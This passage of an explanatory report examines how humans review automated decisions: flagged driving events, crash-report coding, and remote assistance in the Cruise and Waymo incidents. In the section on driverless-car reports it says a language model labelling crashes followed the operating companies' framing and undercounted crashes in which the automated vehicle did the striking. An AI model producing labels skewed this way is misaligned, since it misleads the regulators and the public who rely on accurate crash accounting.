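The simplest rules set a limit on the vehicle's own motion, such as braking harder than 5 metres per second squared. Others use time to collision, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. The calculation assumes that neither driver changes speed, so the result is the same whether the driver behind is about to brake or isn't paying attention.

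A third kind of rule predicts each road user's path for the next few seconds and flags any pair whose outlines would overlap. Unlike a rule that checks only the vehicle ahead, it can detect two cars about to collide at a crossroads.

A simpler rule, such as the acceleration limit in Bianconcini and colleagues' dashcams, often selects events before a learned model analyzes them. The model can combine signals that no single limit captures, but it can't recover an event that the device never saved. Reviewers then watch the candidate events, confirm or reject each one, assign it to a category and note any faults in the data.

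### Why 96% agreement can be mediocre

Suppose two reviewers each watch the same 1,000 clips and mark 40 as near misses, but agree on only 20 of them.

| | Second reviewer marks it | Second reviewer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer marks it | 20 | 20 |
| First reviewer doesn't | 20 | 940 |

The two reviewers agree on 960 of the 1,000 clips (96%), but in 940 of those, neither marks a near miss. When one reviewer does mark a near miss, the other agrees only half the time.

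Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much better the reviewers did than chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If each reviewer marked 4% of the clips at random, both would mark 0.16% of them and both would leave 92.16% unmarked, so they would agree on about 92.3%. Kappa is (0.960 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more agreement than chance.

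Kappa doesn't show who is right. Two reviewers who make the same mistake on every clip have a kappa of 1.

### Three engineers and 204 braking events

Automatic emergency braking stops a car when its software predicts a crash. Manufacturers need to know how often it brakes unnecessarily, and often rely on people to judge this from recordings. *Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) compares human judgements with those of a classifier that follows fixed rules rather than learning from data.

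The researchers ran a simple simulated braking system on drone recordings of real traffic. The system predicted each road user's path up to five seconds ahead, began to brake when the time to collision fell below 1.6 seconds, and braked fully below 0.6 seconds. After they removed incomplete and faulty recordings, 204 braking events remained.

The classifier then simulated what would have happened if the driver hadn't reacted. It moved the car along its recorded path with its acceleration held constant, while the other road user moved as recorded. If the two would have touched, it classed the braking as necessary. It classed the braking as necessary in 36 events and unnecessary in 168.

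Three people with a background in automotive engineering watched replays of the events. For each one, they rated on a five-point scale whether a driver would want the car to brake, whether the situation was critical, whether a collision would have followed without braking, and whether the braking was correct overall. They saw the classifier's verdict and the predicted paths only after giving these ratings, and then rated how far they agreed with the verdict.

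On the overall question, all three engineers gave the same answer for 73.0% of events. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle several raters and graded answers, was 0.697. Betschinske and Peters treat values from 0.67 to 0.80 as acceptable. After seeing the verdict, the engineers gave the same answer for 76.0% of events, but alpha was only 0.120.

The final question was different, and all three engineers strongly agreed with the classifier on about 155 of the 204 events, so they weren't necessarily divided over the verdict. When nearly every answer is the same, chance alone produces high agreement, and a few dissenting answers can bring alpha close to zero.

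The classifier's verdict may have influenced the engineers slightly. Their ratings differed from it by an average of 0.31 points before they saw it and 0.24 points afterwards, although one engineer's average didn't change. The shift could be due to automation bias or to the predicted paths, which were useful new evidence. A proper test would include deliberately wrong verdicts, as Dratsch and colleagues did with mammograms, and have a comparison group judge the same events without them.

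Many of the disagreements seem to be about what counts as necessary. At least one engineer was neutral or disagreed on 21 of the 36 events the classifier called necessary. In 18 of those, very slightly more braking or less acceleration would have prevented the collision, so an engineer could reasonably think an emergency stop was excessive. On events the classifier called unnecessary, all the doubts were about cars that passed very close to someone. The classifier counts only contact, while an engineer may think a near miss is reason enough to brake.

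The replays showed only moving boxes seen from above. Betschinske and Peters suggest that this contributed to the disagreement, because the engineers couldn't see the driver's view or much of the context. Their explanation is plausible but untested, since no engineers judged the same events with video from the car.

People also overlooked faults that software can detect easily. In 38 other events, the recorded outlines of two road users overlapped, which the engineers had been told to report. Each of the three engineers reported between 50% and 97% of these overlaps, and all three missed the same one.

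### A car missing from the log

A replay can also contain errors that even careful viewing won't reveal. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) studied what was happening when drivers took back control from assistance systems that control speed and steering while the driver supervises.

They started with 5,781 takeovers and used nine indicators to select the ones that looked most dangerous. The indicators included a time to collision below two seconds, hard braking, sharp steering and a position far from the centre of the lane. That left 749 takeovers, or 13%, for people to review using both the forward video and the recorded signals.

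In 97 of the 749 cases, reviewers could see on the video a car ahead that was missing from the log, appeared in it late or didn't match what the log recorded. These made up 30% of the 323 cases in which the vehicle was rapidly closing on a car in its path. The recordings don't show whether a sensor, the tracking software or something else was at fault. They also don't show which car a factory-fitted assistance system was tracking, so that system may have detected a car that was missing from the log.

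A reviewer who has only a replay made from such a log would see a driver brake hard on an empty road for no apparent reason, and would naturally label it an unnecessary takeover. A classifier using the same log could reach the same conclusion, and the replay would seem to confirm it. Adding two more reviewers wouldn't help, because they would see the same empty road and agree.

A reviewer who sees only the software's reconstruction of an incident has less independent evidence than a radiologist who studies the same scan the classifier used, because the reconstruction shows only the objects the software detected. The reviewer can correct a wrong conclusion drawn from those objects but cannot correct for an object the software missed.

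Reviewers can also make the opposite error. Betschinske and Peters warn that reviewers who don't know what a braking system reacted to may approve its response to a "ghost object" because the scene looks dangerous for another reason. Reviewers therefore need the log to check what the software was responding to, as well as the video to check the log.

A car missing from the log can also keep an event from reaching a reviewer. Software can't calculate time to collision without that car, and Wang and Zhou had a valid value for only 3,662 of the 5,781 takeovers. In many of the others, there was probably no car ahead or the gap wasn't closing. Hard braking could still flag a takeover with a missing car for review, but if the driver slowed gently, the takeover might trigger none of the nine indicators. The 97 cases therefore include only those found in the selected group.

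Video doesn't always make the right label clear, even for simple categories. The research team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the original labels. The labels separated turns, lane changes and stops at traffic lights from ordinary driving. The new labels matched the originals 79.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.53. Those two figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement.

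### What an audit of flagged events leaves out

A common way to check event labels is to draw a random sample of flagged events and count how many are real. Wang, Li and Zhou (2026) did this in *DriveDNA*, using a dataset of 975 hours of human driving in which fixed rules flagged six kinds of manoeuvre. Five people watched video of the sampled events. The last column of the table gives the positive predictive value, which the researchers call precision.

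| Manoeuvre | Events flagged | Events checked | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | 36,004 | 999 | 99.6% |
| Speeding up | 44,537 | 999 | 98.6% |
| Following another car | 127,991 | 1,000 | 96.8% |
| Driving round a curve | 10,688 | 1,000 | 95.9% |
| Turning at an intersection | 34,706 | 1,000 | 94.8% |
| Changing lanes | 37,287 | 36,488 | 61.2% |

Flags from the first five rules are very reliable. For lane changes, the researchers deliberately used loose rules and then had people check nearly every candidate. These rules did especially poorly on several Ford models, where faulty tracking of the lane lines made the car seem to drift sideways. As with mammography machines, a reviewer who knew only the average reliability would trust the flags from these models too much.

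The high figures may not carry over to crashes and near misses, which are far rarer than slowing down or turning.

The audit also can't show how many events the rules missed. About 35,900 of the flagged slowdowns were real. If the drivers actually slowed down 40,000 times, the rule found 90% of them. If they slowed down 100,000 times, it found 36%. The audit would give 99.6% in both cases. A team that judged its rule by this figure alone would be tempted to make the rule stricter, which usually removes false flags but misses more real events.

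To estimate how many events software misses, reviewers have to check a random sample of unflagged clips as well. Suppose the software divides a fleet's driving into 1,000,000 clips and flags 10,000, of which 95% show real events. Reviewers then watch 1,000 of the 990,000 unflagged clips and find five events. That rate of 0.5% implies about 4,950 missed events. The software has therefore found 9,500 of roughly 14,450 events, an estimated sensitivity of about 66%. Because the sample contained only five events, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 85%.

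A random sample of unflagged recordings can easily miss very rare events. Reviewers confirmed 143 crashes among the 735,000 harsh-driving events that Bianconcini and colleagues analysed. Even if the models had flagged none of those crashes, fewer than one in five random samples of 1,000 recordings would have contained one. A team can improve its chances of finding missed crashes by checking a larger share of the recordings that fell just short of being flagged and a smaller share of the rest, then weighting the results. If reviewers watch one in ten recordings from a group, each crash they find there counts as ten.

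The sample also has to be drawn before any events are filtered out. Bianconcini and colleagues' random sample of negatives, for example, included only recordings that the device had saved. A vehicle that brushed a cyclist at walking pace might never pass the acceleration limit, so the company would have to look for such cases in continuous recordings, drivers' reports or insurance claims.

This kind of audit also depends on what reviewers are shown. Wang and colleagues gave small models that can interpret images four still frames from each of 1,800 verified events and asked which of six manoeuvres they showed. The best model was right 35.0% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. It recognized 98% of car-following clips but only 9% of clips of a driver slowing down and 1% of lane changes. Stills show where the cars are but not how they are moving, so they are probably a poor basis for human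 reviewers' decisions too.

### Crash reports as the answer key

When police in the United States report a crash, they usually fill in coded fields, such as the type of crash and the weather, and write a short account of what happened. Researchers can have a model classify the account and compare its answer with the coded field, although the field may be wrong.

Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Improving Crash Data Quality with Large Language Models*, examined crashes in Kentucky that resulted from an earlier crash, for example when a driver hits the end of the queue behind it. An earlier check had found that only 8–13% of the crashes with this code in 2015–2017 were coded correctly, while police had left many real cases unmarked. One reason was that officers confused a second crash with a second impact in the same crash.

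Four analysts read 16,656 accounts and confirmed 3,803 such crashes. The best model trained on their labels correctly labeled 95% of accounts from a later year. The researchers had first narrowed the pool to crashes that were close together in time and place and whose accounts contained certain words, so the 95% doesn't cover any real cases that these filters removed. A review of Kentucky crash reports took about three minutes per account, so reading an account of each of the state's roughly 150,000 crashes a year would take about 7,500 hours.

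If a coded field is unreliable, a model that reproduces it well may be reproducing its mistakes. In *Accuracy is Not Agreement*, Bhagat, Shihab and Sharma (2025) had models read accounts of crashes in Iowa and decide whether each crash had happened at an intersection. Four experts did the same for 50 of the accounts. The most accurate of the five specialised models matched the coded field 83.0% of the time, but its kappa with the experts was 0.41. Another specialised model matched the field 81.4% of the time and had a kappa of 0.67. Four general-purpose language models matched it 77–80% of the time but had kappas of 0.72–0.81.

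In one case, a car was slowing to turn right when another hit it from behind and pushed it into the intersection. The most accurate model gave a 93% probability that this was an intersection crash, largely because the word "intersection" appeared in the account. The experts disagreed because the impact happened before the car reached the intersection.

The experts matched the coded field only 49–67% of the time, so an "accurate" model here is one that matches a record the experts often rejected. But the results don't show that more accurate models generally agree less with the experts. The gap between the two specialised models is about four accounts, and the two most accurate language models also agreed best with the experts. Bhagat and colleagues also report two conflicting kappas for agreement among the experts, 0.25 and 0.58, and if the lower one is right, the experts were a poor standard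 too.

Raw agreement can mislead even more when one answer is very common. In *Benchmarking Frontier Large Language Models Against Official Crash Database Coding*, Bharati, Khatri and Bharati (2026) had six language models fill in six coded fields for 4,194 fatal crashes in Arkansas.

| Method | Agreement with the official code | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the most common code | 76.5% | 0 |
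| Simple keyword rules | 57.1% | 0.264 |
| Best language model (GPT-5.5 High) | 38.5% | 0.275 |

Always choosing the most common code gives the highest agreement with the official codes, even though this method ignores the written account. The language models had low raw agreement mainly because they were told to answer "unknown" when the account didn't give enough information, and the accounts, which averaged 35 words, often left out the lighting or the road surface. GPT-5.5 High gave a definite code only 43% of the time, but 89% of those codes matched the official one. Where it answered "unknown", a reviewer would need evidence from outside the account.

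### Who hit whom in driverless-car reports?

The operating company writes the account in federal crash reports on driverless vehicles. Jang compared the labels Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave these accounts with the same reports' coded fields, which the model didn't see. The labels matched the fields on airbag deployment for 95.3% of crashes, but on crash type for only 74.4%.

The model's labels matched the recorded contact areas 86.7% of the time on whether the automated vehicle struck the other vehicle or was struck by it. Because the automated vehicle is usually the one struck, this rate can be high even if the model misses most of the crashes in which it did the striking. In one subset, the recorded contact areas showed that the automated vehicle did the striking in 26 crashes, and the model agreed on only seven of them. Using the model's labels instead of the recorded contact areas would lower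 the share of crashes in which the automated vehicle is counted as the striking vehicle from 10.7% to 4.1%.

Jang told the model to consider only the points of contact and ignore fault, but it still tended to follow the company's framing. The contact areas are a better check on the model's labels than the company's written account. The company supplies both, but a field for the damaged part of a vehicle leaves less room for framing than a paragraph does.

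Companies' accounts also omit important facts. Jang used the model to classify whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. The model's answer was no for 20 of the 112 crashes in which the coded fields recorded an airbag deployment, and none of those 20 accounts mentioned the airbag. Changing only the operator's name, an irrelevant detail, also changed the answer in 14% of test cases.

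Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) coded the same federal data by hand in *Rise of the machines*. They read the accounts of crashes from July 2021 to December 2024, accepted a label when two of them agreed, and settled the remaining cases by discussion. They judged that 159 of 736 crashes, or 22%, were or might have been serious enough for a reasonable person to call the police.

As a check, they looked at whether the reports mentioned police involvement. Reports did so for 68% of the crashes they had labelled as serious enough, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 16% of the rest. This suggests the labels were sensible overall, but it doesn't show that each one was right, since people don't always call the police when they should.

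The researchers concluded that the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 22 of the 159 more serious crashes, or 14%. That is much closer to the 10.7% in Jang's coded fields than to the model's 4.1%, so the human readers may have been less influenced by the companies' framing than the model was. But the two studies selected their crashes differently, and the researchers, unlike Jang's model, could consult the coded fields.

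Teoh and colleagues consider hand-coding unsustainable as driverless fleets grow. Since June 2025, a higher reporting threshold has excluded many minor incidents, which should reduce the work. The higher threshold won't help with missing text, however. Companies had redacted part of nearly every account, and some entirely.

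## What can a remote human correct while a driverless vehicle is on the road?

To correct a driverless vehicle during a trip, a person has to see the problem, understand it and respond before the vehicle acts, a time limit that doesn't apply to an analyst labelling a crash afterwards. In San Francisco in 2023, a car acted on a wrong label before anyone could correct it. In Austin in 2026, a vehicle stopped and sent a request for help, but the person who replied gave the wrong answer.

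### A twentieth of a second in San Francisco

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked but hit her and ran over her. Its collision detection software labelled the impact a side collision, so the car pulled over when it should have stayed put, dragging her about 20 feet.

The safety engineer Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned into a single timeline.

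| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
| By 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 | The software responds to the wheel slip and begins a gradual stop |
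| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The car stood still for about a twentieth of a second. Nobody could have overridden the label in that time, and the remote staff in Arizona connected only after the car had started moving again.

The remote agents also had little chance of cutting the manoeuvre short. If they connected at the five-second mark, the car began to stop on its own less than a second later. Even with a button that halted the car instantly, an agent would have needed time to understand a confusing scene, and could probably have prevented only the last part of the dragging.

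A human override might have done more if the wheel hadn't slipped. Cruise's cars could travel up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over. At 7.7 mph, this car's top speed during the manoeuvre, another 80 feet would have taken about seven seconds, possibly long enough for an alert agent to intervene.

### What the remote staff saw

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's response to the collision, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's report with a California regulator. The firm didn't interview the two remote agents whose accounts matter most, because one declined and the other didn't reply. It relied instead on notes that a Cruise employee had made about a week after the collision. According to the notes, one agent saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could hear bumps, and the other saw the car already pulling over.

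The car also sent a three-second video of the impact. The video reached the agents' screens after the car had begun to pull over, according to the Fortune article *In a single night* (Mathews, 2024). Another agent working that night told Mathews that nobody at Cruise had ever contacted them about the collision.

If the car had remained stopped, a remote agent might have been able to locate the pedestrian. Koopman notes that the pedestrian's feet and lower legs were visible in a left-side camera throughout. When the regulator NHTSA asked the next morning whether remote staff could detect that she was trapped, a Cruise manager said yes.

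But more time might not have been enough. According to notes from Cruise's preparation for that meeting, the remote team had called the crash a "minor collision", for which the planned response was to pull over. This assessment can't have caused the manoeuvre, which began before the staff connected. But if they judged the collision minor after seeing a pedestrian land on the hood, they might also have approved the manoeuvre had the car waited for them. Koopman considers the low initial severity rating unexplained.

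The information that reached the remote centre also didn't reach the people who needed it. The car had generated the data within seconds. At 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the collision, a Cruise engineer looked at that data and told colleagues that the car had moved with the pedestrian underneath.

Later that day, a Cruise employee told an official at the California Public Utilities Commission that the car had "immediately stopped and contacted remote assistance", according to the official's statement in a CPUC (2023) filing. That account omits the 20 feet the car moved after stopping, and could suggest that a person had input before it moved.

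### Stopping long enough for someone to look

Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote staff after a collision, even if it blocks traffic. Cruise had reasons to clear the road quickly, since San Francisco officials had repeatedly complained about its cars blocking traffic. But with the illustrative figures used earlier, a car should stay put if there is more than a 0.1% chance that someone is trapped underneath. If remote staff check promptly, the car may block the lane for half a minute instead of waiting for a recovery crew.

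Cruise changed its software so that the car would have remained stationary in the same collision. In its recall report, Cruise estimated that without the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Remote agents would therefore get almost no practice at recognizing one. According to its *ODI Resume* (2025), NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025 because the recall addressed the defect and Cruise had ceased operations. Road data will therefore never show how well the new software would have handled such collisions.

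An error in the map can also cause a wrong label. Cruise reported that its car failed to recognize that it was already in the outermost lane, which contributed to its decision to pull over. A person looking at the video could easily have spotted this error, but only if the car had waited.

In January 2026, a Waymo vehicle hit a child in Santa Monica and stopped in its lane almost immediately, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the vehicle to the kerb. In San Francisco, a bystander made the call, about two minutes after the impact. The Santa Monica agent had an easier case, because the child had got up and walked to the side of the road, but the agent also had time to deal with it.

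### A wrong answer in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a vehicle with an automated driving system passed a school bus in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026. The bus had stopped in the right-hand westbound lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop.

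An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first to stop. It sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo vehicle did, and nobody crashed.

The vehicle correctly stopped and waited for a person's answer, as Cruise's car should have done, but that answer made the outcome worse.

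The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent was wrong. Its account is preliminary. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months. The agency is also investigating a case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*.

Poor light or weather is unlikely to explain the agent's answer, because it was daylight and the weather was clear. The agent was in the United States, so distance from an overseas centre can't be the cause. A normal network delay wouldn't explain the answer either, because the bus's signals were on before the vehicle sent the prompt and were still on when the vehicle drove on. Three cars passed between the bus and the Waymo vehicle and may have briefly blocked the view. Seeing other drivers carry on could also have persuaded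 the agent that the signals were off.

### Two ways to pass a school bus

Waymo vehicles had already been passing school buses in Austin for a different reason. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes these cases to its software, which the company designed to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, some vehicles slowed or stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software wrongly classified them as blocking the bus. Waymo installed a fix on all affected vehicles by 17 November.

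The January vehicle passed the bus about two months after that fix. Waymo had changed the software so that it no longer prioritized clearing the way for a bus over staying stopped for one, but a vehicle could still drive on if a remote agent gave the wrong answer.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the regulator had identified took place after Waymo completed the fix. This doesn't show how many involved remote agents. A better classifier would help if the software caused the later incidents, but if agents caused them, Waymo would need a different way of asking for and using their answers.

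Waymo replied that it had improved its vehicles' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, but not every incident leads to a citation. Waymo's recall report shows that the first known incident, in September 2025, did not.

### How much a "No" is worth

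A vehicle that has stopped for a possible school bus can drive on or keep waiting. Suppose driving past active signals is 200 times as bad as waiting unnecessarily. By the rule derived earlier, the vehicle should wait whenever the probability that the signals are active exceeds 1/201, or about 0.5%.

Suppose also that the vehicle estimates that probability at 50% and that agents answer wrongly 2% of the time. In 1,000 such stops, the signals are active in 500, and agents wrongly answer "No" in 10 of those. In the other 500 stops, they correctly answer "No" 490 times. Of the 500 "No" answers, 10 are therefore wrong, so after a "No" the probability that the signals are active is still 2%, four times the threshold.

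The vehicle should keep waiting or consult a second person. Driving on after all 500 answers would do as much harm as 2,000 needless waits, while staying put after all of them would cause 490.

The value of an answer depends heavily on the vehicle's initial confidence. The values in the last column of the table are calculated on the assumption that the two agents' errors are independent.

| Vehicle's estimate that signals are active | After one "No" | After two "No" answers |
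|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | Below 0.01% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 15.5% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 67% | 4.0% |

At 10%, the vehicle can drive on after one "No". At 50% or 90%, it needs two. At 99%, it should wait even after two people have said the signals are off.

But the second agent's errors probably won't be independent, because both agents look at the same video. If a truck hides the stop arms from the first agent, it may hide them from the second too. With a starting probability of 50%, two "No" answers bring the risk below the threshold only if the second agent repeats fewer than about a quarter of the first agent's mistakes. A view from another camera, or the same view a few seconds later, could be more useful than another person.

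The 2% error rate also has to come from school buses that the software finds difficult, because agents might be wrong 2% of the time across all their work but 10% of the time on those buses. A "No" would then leave a 10% chance that the signals were active. A company can measure the error rate for these stops by checking recordings afterwards.

A driverless vehicle usually loses little time by waiting at a school bus. Once the children are on board, the driver retracts the stop arms and the vehicle can detect that the way is clear. A second opinion from a remote human is most useful when the software has mistaken some other parked vehicle for a school bus, because the signals it is waiting for will never change.

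### The form of the question

The Austin prompt combined two questions: whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" could mean that it wasn't a school bus, that its signals were off or that the agent couldn't see any signals. These answers should affect the driverless vehicle's decision differently, and the last provides very little information.

The prompt would be more useful as separate questions. An agent could first identify the vehicle, then report whether its lights were flashing and whether a stop arm was out, with "can't tell" as a possible answer to each. This would take a few seconds longer, but the driverless vehicle was already stopped.

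A yes-or-no answer also leaves out how confident the agent is. An agent who thinks there is a 30% chance that the signals are active can reasonably answer "No", because "No" is more likely to be correct. But if the threshold for staying put is 0.5%, the vehicle should stay put, and the agent's answer doesn't give it enough information to decide what to do.

Asking "Is it safe to pass?" would make the stakes clearer, but it would also require the agent to judge traffic that the vehicle's sensors may detect better. A company could instead keep the factual questions and tell agents to rule out active signals only when they can clearly see that the lights are off and the stop arms are folded.

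How often the software sends such prompts may also matter. If it sends one at the slightest suspicion, the correct answer will nearly always be "No", and agents may come to expect that. The low-prevalence effect described earlier could then lead them to miss active signals. Sending fewer prompts would avoid this problem but leave more decisions to the software alone.

### Can the vehicle refuse bad advice?

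Senator Edward J. Markey, who wants federal rules for remote staff, questioned seven companies about these workers in February 2026. According to his office's report, all seven assured him that their driving systems would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox said its robotaxi would not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", even if the remote agent had outdated information.

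The companies have good reasons to leave the vehicle in control. The agent sees the road through a network connection that can slow down or fail, while the vehicle's sensors keep tracking what is around it. If a cyclist appears after an agent has approved a turn, the vehicle should brake without waiting for new advice. The companies also say their systems can do every driving task safely without remote help.

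The Senate office argues that the Austin case casts doubt on their assurances. The case does show that a vehicle followed bad advice, though one case can't show how often this happens. It also suggests a basic limit on the safeguard, because a vehicle can recognize dangerous advice only if it has evidence against it, and it usually requests help when its own evidence is unclear. The safeguard should work well when an agent suggests a path through a pedestrian whom the sensors can see, but it is much weaker when the agent is wrong about what the software couldn't determine.

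The vehicle could still have treated the agent's "No" as evidence to combine with its own estimate. If it had estimated a 50% chance that the signals were active, it should have rejected the advice, even without proof that the agent was wrong. NTSB's account doesn't give the Austin vehicle's actual estimate, which may have been much lower.

The same reasoning supports following a "Yes" more readily than a "No", because a wrong "Yes" makes the vehicle wait unnecessarily, while a wrong "No" can put a child at risk. It is therefore sensible for the vehicle to require more evidence to drive on than to stay stopped.

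A vehicle shouldn't always follow a person's advice to stop, because standing still is sometimes dangerous, for example on a railway crossing or in the way of an ambulance. There was a reason for Waymo's software to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, although the software applied it wrongly at school buses. The evidence needed to reject a person's advice should depend on the harm each possible mistake would do.

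Tesla gives its remote staff more power. They can drive a vehicle themselves, at up to 10 mph, so they can move it when the software can't find a way forward. But this also makes their mistakes harder to contain and the quality of the connection more important.

### When a delay matters

The network delays that the companies reported to the Senate office varied widely. The table lists the one-way delays and how far a vehicle would travel in that time at 35 mph, the speed limit on the Austin street.

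| Company | One-way delay in milliseconds | Distance at 35 mph |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 5–7 feet |
| Waymo, US agents | 150 | 8 feet |
| Nuro | 200 | 10 feet |
| Waymo, overseas agents | 250 | 13 feet |
| Motional, vehicle to agent | 300 | 15 feet |

These figures are mostly averages, and the worst cases are longer. May Mobility reported delays of up to 500 milliseconds and Zoox up to 333. Aurora and Tesla provided neither an average nor a worst case. Motional's signals travel faster from agent to vehicle, taking 80 milliseconds.

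The Senate office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. It found no research or federal standard that sets a limit for remote assistance, where the vehicle keeps control. The tasks differ enough that the 300-millisecond figure shouldn't be applied to remote assistance.

A remote driver's steering corrections all depend on the connection. If the delay is 300 milliseconds each way, a vehicle moving at 10 mph travels about nine feet after something appears in front of it before the driver's command could arrive, even if the driver reacts instantly. Tesla's actual delay could be shorter or longer.

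The same delay matters much less for an agent advising a stationary vehicle, because the agent needs several seconds to understand the scene and another tenth of a second adds little. In Austin, a car drove past the bus between the prompt and the agent's answer. The agent wrongly answered "No," and a faster connection would have delivered that answer slightly sooner without correcting it.

A remote agent's correct answer can become dangerous if the scene changes before the vehicle acts on it. For example, an agent may report that a bus's signals are off just before the bus driver switches them on. The vehicle should check the scene again before moving and discard the answer if anything relevant has changed, whether the delay came from the agent or the network.

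Several companies design their vehicles to reach a "minimal risk condition", typically by pulling over, if they can't contact an agent in time. The Cruise collision shows why pulling over shouldn't be automatic: it can itself go wrong, and after an impact it may be the most dangerous option. If the vehicle can't determine where everyone is, staying put is the better default unless its position creates a greater danger.

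### Seventy agents for 3,000 vehicles

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty for its 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. About half of its agents are in Arizona and Michigan and half are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The US staff include a specialist team that handles collisions, talks to police and arranges towing, so fewer agents may be available to answer ordinary requests.

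Whether 70 agents are enough depends on how often vehicles need help, which all seven companies refused to tell the Senate office. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds and all 3,000 vehicles are on the road, one request per vehicle per hour would occupy 25 agents on average. Three requests per vehicle per hour would require 75, so 70 agents would fall steadily behind.

An average can also obscure sudden peaks in demand. If a power cut turned off a city's traffic lights, hundreds of vehicles might need help at once. Agents would then have to answer faster or leave vehicles waiting in the road, and pressure to clear the queue could make them less careful. In the pathology experiment described earlier, time pressure led to larger errors after wrong AI advice, though remote agents may respond differently.

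Requiring a second opinion on every request would double the number of agents needed, from 25 to 50 in the first example. Requiring one only before a vehicle passes a possible school bus, or moves after hitting someone, would add far fewer agents because such requests should be a small share of the total.

More agents wouldn't have helped in San Francisco unless the car had waited for one of them, because even an agent continuously watching only that car could not have reacted in a twentieth of a second. Cruise's staff did monitor the fleet around the clock, according to Mathews, and they also suggested routes to cars that were stuck.

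Agents' error rates matter as much as their workload. If each of Waymo's 3,000 vehicles sent just one request a day, a 2% error rate would produce 60 wrong answers daily. Most might only send a vehicle on a detour or keep it waiting. To find the dangerous ones, a company would have to check a sample of answers against recordings, including answers that led to no incident. The Austin bus had cameras that recorded vehicles passing its stop arms, but most places where a vehicle requests help have no independent record.

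## Who should decide which cases a human sees?

In remote assistance, the vehicle's software determines when a person gets involved. In most of the imaging studies described so far, a radiologist looked at every image and then deferred to the classifier or overrode it. A hospital could instead adopt a rule that assigns each case to the classifier, a radiologist or both. Such a rule is appealing in screening because more than 99% of mammograms show no cancer, as Bernstein and colleagues point out, so radiologists spend nearly all their reading time on healthy women.

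### Passing on the doubtful cases

The oldest rule of this kind is the reject option, which *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces to a 1970 paper by Chow. The classifier answers when it is confident and otherwise passes the case to a person. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and passing a case on carries a fixed penalty, *c*. The expected penalty for answering is 1 minus the classifier's confidence, so it should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − *c*, or 90% if *c* is 0.1.

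That version treats all errors as equally bad. It would clear a woman with an 8% chance of cancer, because the classifier is 92% confident that she is healthy. A screening service needs two cut-offs. Suppose, as before, that a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, and that a human reading is 0.2 times as bad as a false alarm, counting the radiologist's time and likely mistakes. If *p* is the probability of cancer, the expected harm, measured in false alarms, is 50*p* for clearing the woman automatically and 1 − *p* for recalling her automatically. The classifier should then clear women below 0.4%, recall women above 80% and leave everyone in between to a radiologist. An ordinary flag, with its 11% chance of cancer, would go to the radiologist.

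The rule works only if the confidence score is a good guide to the classifier's errors. One way to improve the score is to run several models on the same image. The usual method averages their outputs and applies a fixed cut-off. In *DEGRE*, Hong, Bach and colleagues (2026) trained a small additional network that also takes account of how much the models disagree. They tested it on 12 collections of medical scans, measuring the error rate on the cases the system kept, averaged over every share of cases it could keep. This average was 68.2% lower than with the usual method. The result shows that the network identifies the models' errors well, but not that a clinician would do better on the cases handed over.

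### Learning where the human is better

A fixed *c* assumes that the human is equally good at every case. Learning to defer drops that assumption by training the assignment on the human's past errors as well as the model's. Mozannar and Sontag write the quantity to minimize as

L(*h*, *r*) = E[ 1{*h*(*X*) ≠ *Y*} · 1{*r*(*X*) = 0} + 1{*M* ≠ *Y*} · 1{*r*(*X*) = 1} ].

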